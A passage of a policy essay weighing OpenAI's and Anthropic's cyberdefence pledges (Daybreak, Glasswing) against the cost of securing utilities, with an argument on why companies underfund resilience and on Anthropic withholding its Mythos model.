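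OpenAI has partly recognized this. It is running a pilot with MS-ISAC, the information-sharing center for state and local governments that CISA stopped funding, to pair Daybreak with training and hands-on help. Anthropic's June expansion also sensibly includes many suppliers whose software other organizations use. If a supplier fixes a flaw in a controller, hundreds of utilities can install the same patch without finding the flaw themselves.

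### How large the sums are

If one security specialist could look after 20 of America's 152,000 public water systems, the country would need 7,600 specialists. At $120,000 a year each, they would cost $912 million a year. This estimate is crude. Many systems are tiny and may have no controllers to protect, but the estimate also leaves out new equipment and every other kind of utility.

OpenAI's $1 billion would cover about 13 months of that bill if it were cash. Divided equally among the water systems, it would give each one about $6,600 in credits, which a utility can't use to pay employees, and leave nothing for power companies, banks or local governments. If the pledge costs OpenAI $400 million, that is less than the nearly $500 million the White House proposed cutting from CISA's budget in a single year.

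The sums are modest but not trivial relative to the donors' revenue. OpenAI's annualized revenue had passed $20 billion by the end of 2025, so a cost of $400 million would be about 2% of that. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $14 billion two months before Glasswing. The program's $100 million in credits would cost $40 million on the same assumption, which with the $4 million in cash comes to about 0.3% of annualized revenue. Both companies have grown since.

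Anthropic's cash donation to open-source security looks particularly small next to its political spending. By November 2026 it had given $40 million to Public First Action, ten times what it donated to open-source security at Glasswing's launch. Outside reviewers had not yet checked about 31,600 of its candidate flaws by then. If each review cost $1,000, checking them all would have cost about $32 million. Anthropic presumably also pays the six security firms that do the reviews, and those fees aren't part of the announced $4 million. The comparison is a little unfair, because qualified reviewers are scarce and the maintainers couldn't have handled so many reports at once. Still, cash for reviewers and maintainers would relieve the shortage Anthropic describes, while more credits would mostly produce more findings.

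The OpenAI Foundation compares better, with $130 million in resilience grants. That is far more than OpenAI spends on lobbying and over five times what Greg and Anna Brockman gave to Leading the Future. The grants are the strongest evidence in the table that an industry donor will pay for defenses that don't use its products. Their value depends on where the money goes, since the Foundation's resilience program also covers model safety and research on young people.

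Small programs can be worth far more than they cost. Anthropic estimates that cybercrime does around $500 billion of damage a year. If Glasswing prevented a thousandth of one year's damage, it would save $500 million, five times the list price of its credits. But the current programs are hard to describe as a full defense against a problem this large. OpenAI expects attacks to become "far more widespread and sophisticated" within months, and its main response is a subsidy that it expects to run out in about six months.

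The timing of OpenAI's pledge gives critics another reason for doubt. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) connects the pledge with concern about the Hugging Face break-in and the launch of OpenAI's more capable Astra model. OpenAI had a reputation to repair, but it also had new evidence that the danger was real, so the timing doesn't establish why it made the pledge.

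### Why donors give too little

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, explains why companies would underinvest in resilience even if they believed in it. In this account, resilience is a public good that benefits everyone, including those who contribute nothing. But only a few companies would have to slow down, limit how people use their models, or keep staff and equipment ready for an emergency. Each company therefore has a reason to wait for others to act.

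Suppose fixing a set of flaws in Linux would cost $10 million and save each of 20 technology companies $2 million. Together they would save $40 million, but any company that paid for the work alone would lose $8 million. If Anthropic paid, for example, OpenAI's servers would also become safer at no cost to OpenAI.

Credits partly avoid this problem because they bring new users to the donor and not to its rivals. This may explain why Anthropic pledged 25 times as much in credits as it donated in cash, and why there is so much money for using a donor's model to find flaws and so little for the people who have to fix them. A sincere company with competitors would face the same incentives, so this explanation doesn't assume bad faith.

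Mengesha, who writes about developers' safety policies in general, identifies another obstacle to cooperation. In experiments based on climate change, groups had to contribute enough money to avoid a catastrophe. Cooperation collapsed when the players didn't know how much was enough, even though they preferred to cooperate and understood the stakes. Corporate donations may face the same obstacle, because nobody knows how much defense a country needs against next year's models.

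He proposes a public registry where developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what they would do in a given emergency, what would trigger that response, and how much money or staff they would commit. A company might have to post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act. For example, OpenAI could promise to fund emergency repairs at water utilities once an open-weight model reached a certain level of hacking ability. Such a promise would be easier to check than a press release and expensive to break.

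The registry would improve coordination, but it wouldn't give donors more money or make them more willing to donate it. Mengesha thinks prevention still deserves priority for the worst risks, and that governments and companies need to prepare because prevention will sometimes fail. He doesn't offer resilience as a replacement for controls on models.

### Glasswing depended on holding back a model

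Glasswing, the industry's best-known defensive program, began when Anthropic gave its Mythos model to selected defenders and withheld it from the public. In May, Anthropic explained that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. The restriction was voluntary, but it did what an upstream rule on release would do.

The restriction complemented the defensive work. If Anthropic had published the model's weights in April, attackers could have searched for the same flaws on the same day as Mozilla and Microsoft.

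Anthropic probably also lost sales by holding the model back, and lost sales, unlike credits, don't bring in new customers. The decision is therefore better evidence that the company took the danger seriously than the $100 million in credits is. But a famous model that few people can use is also good publicity, and a company short of chips gives up less by limiting access.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both kept some controls as their programs have grown. In October, Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a verification program that has three levels of access and now also covers newer models. OpenAI approves organizations before they can use Daybreak. In September, it extended access to Ukraine's government to help defend civilian systems there.

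In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. If that forecast were right, the head start Anthropic gave defenders would end between December 2026 and June 2027. In early November, at least 4,458 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers had no known patch.
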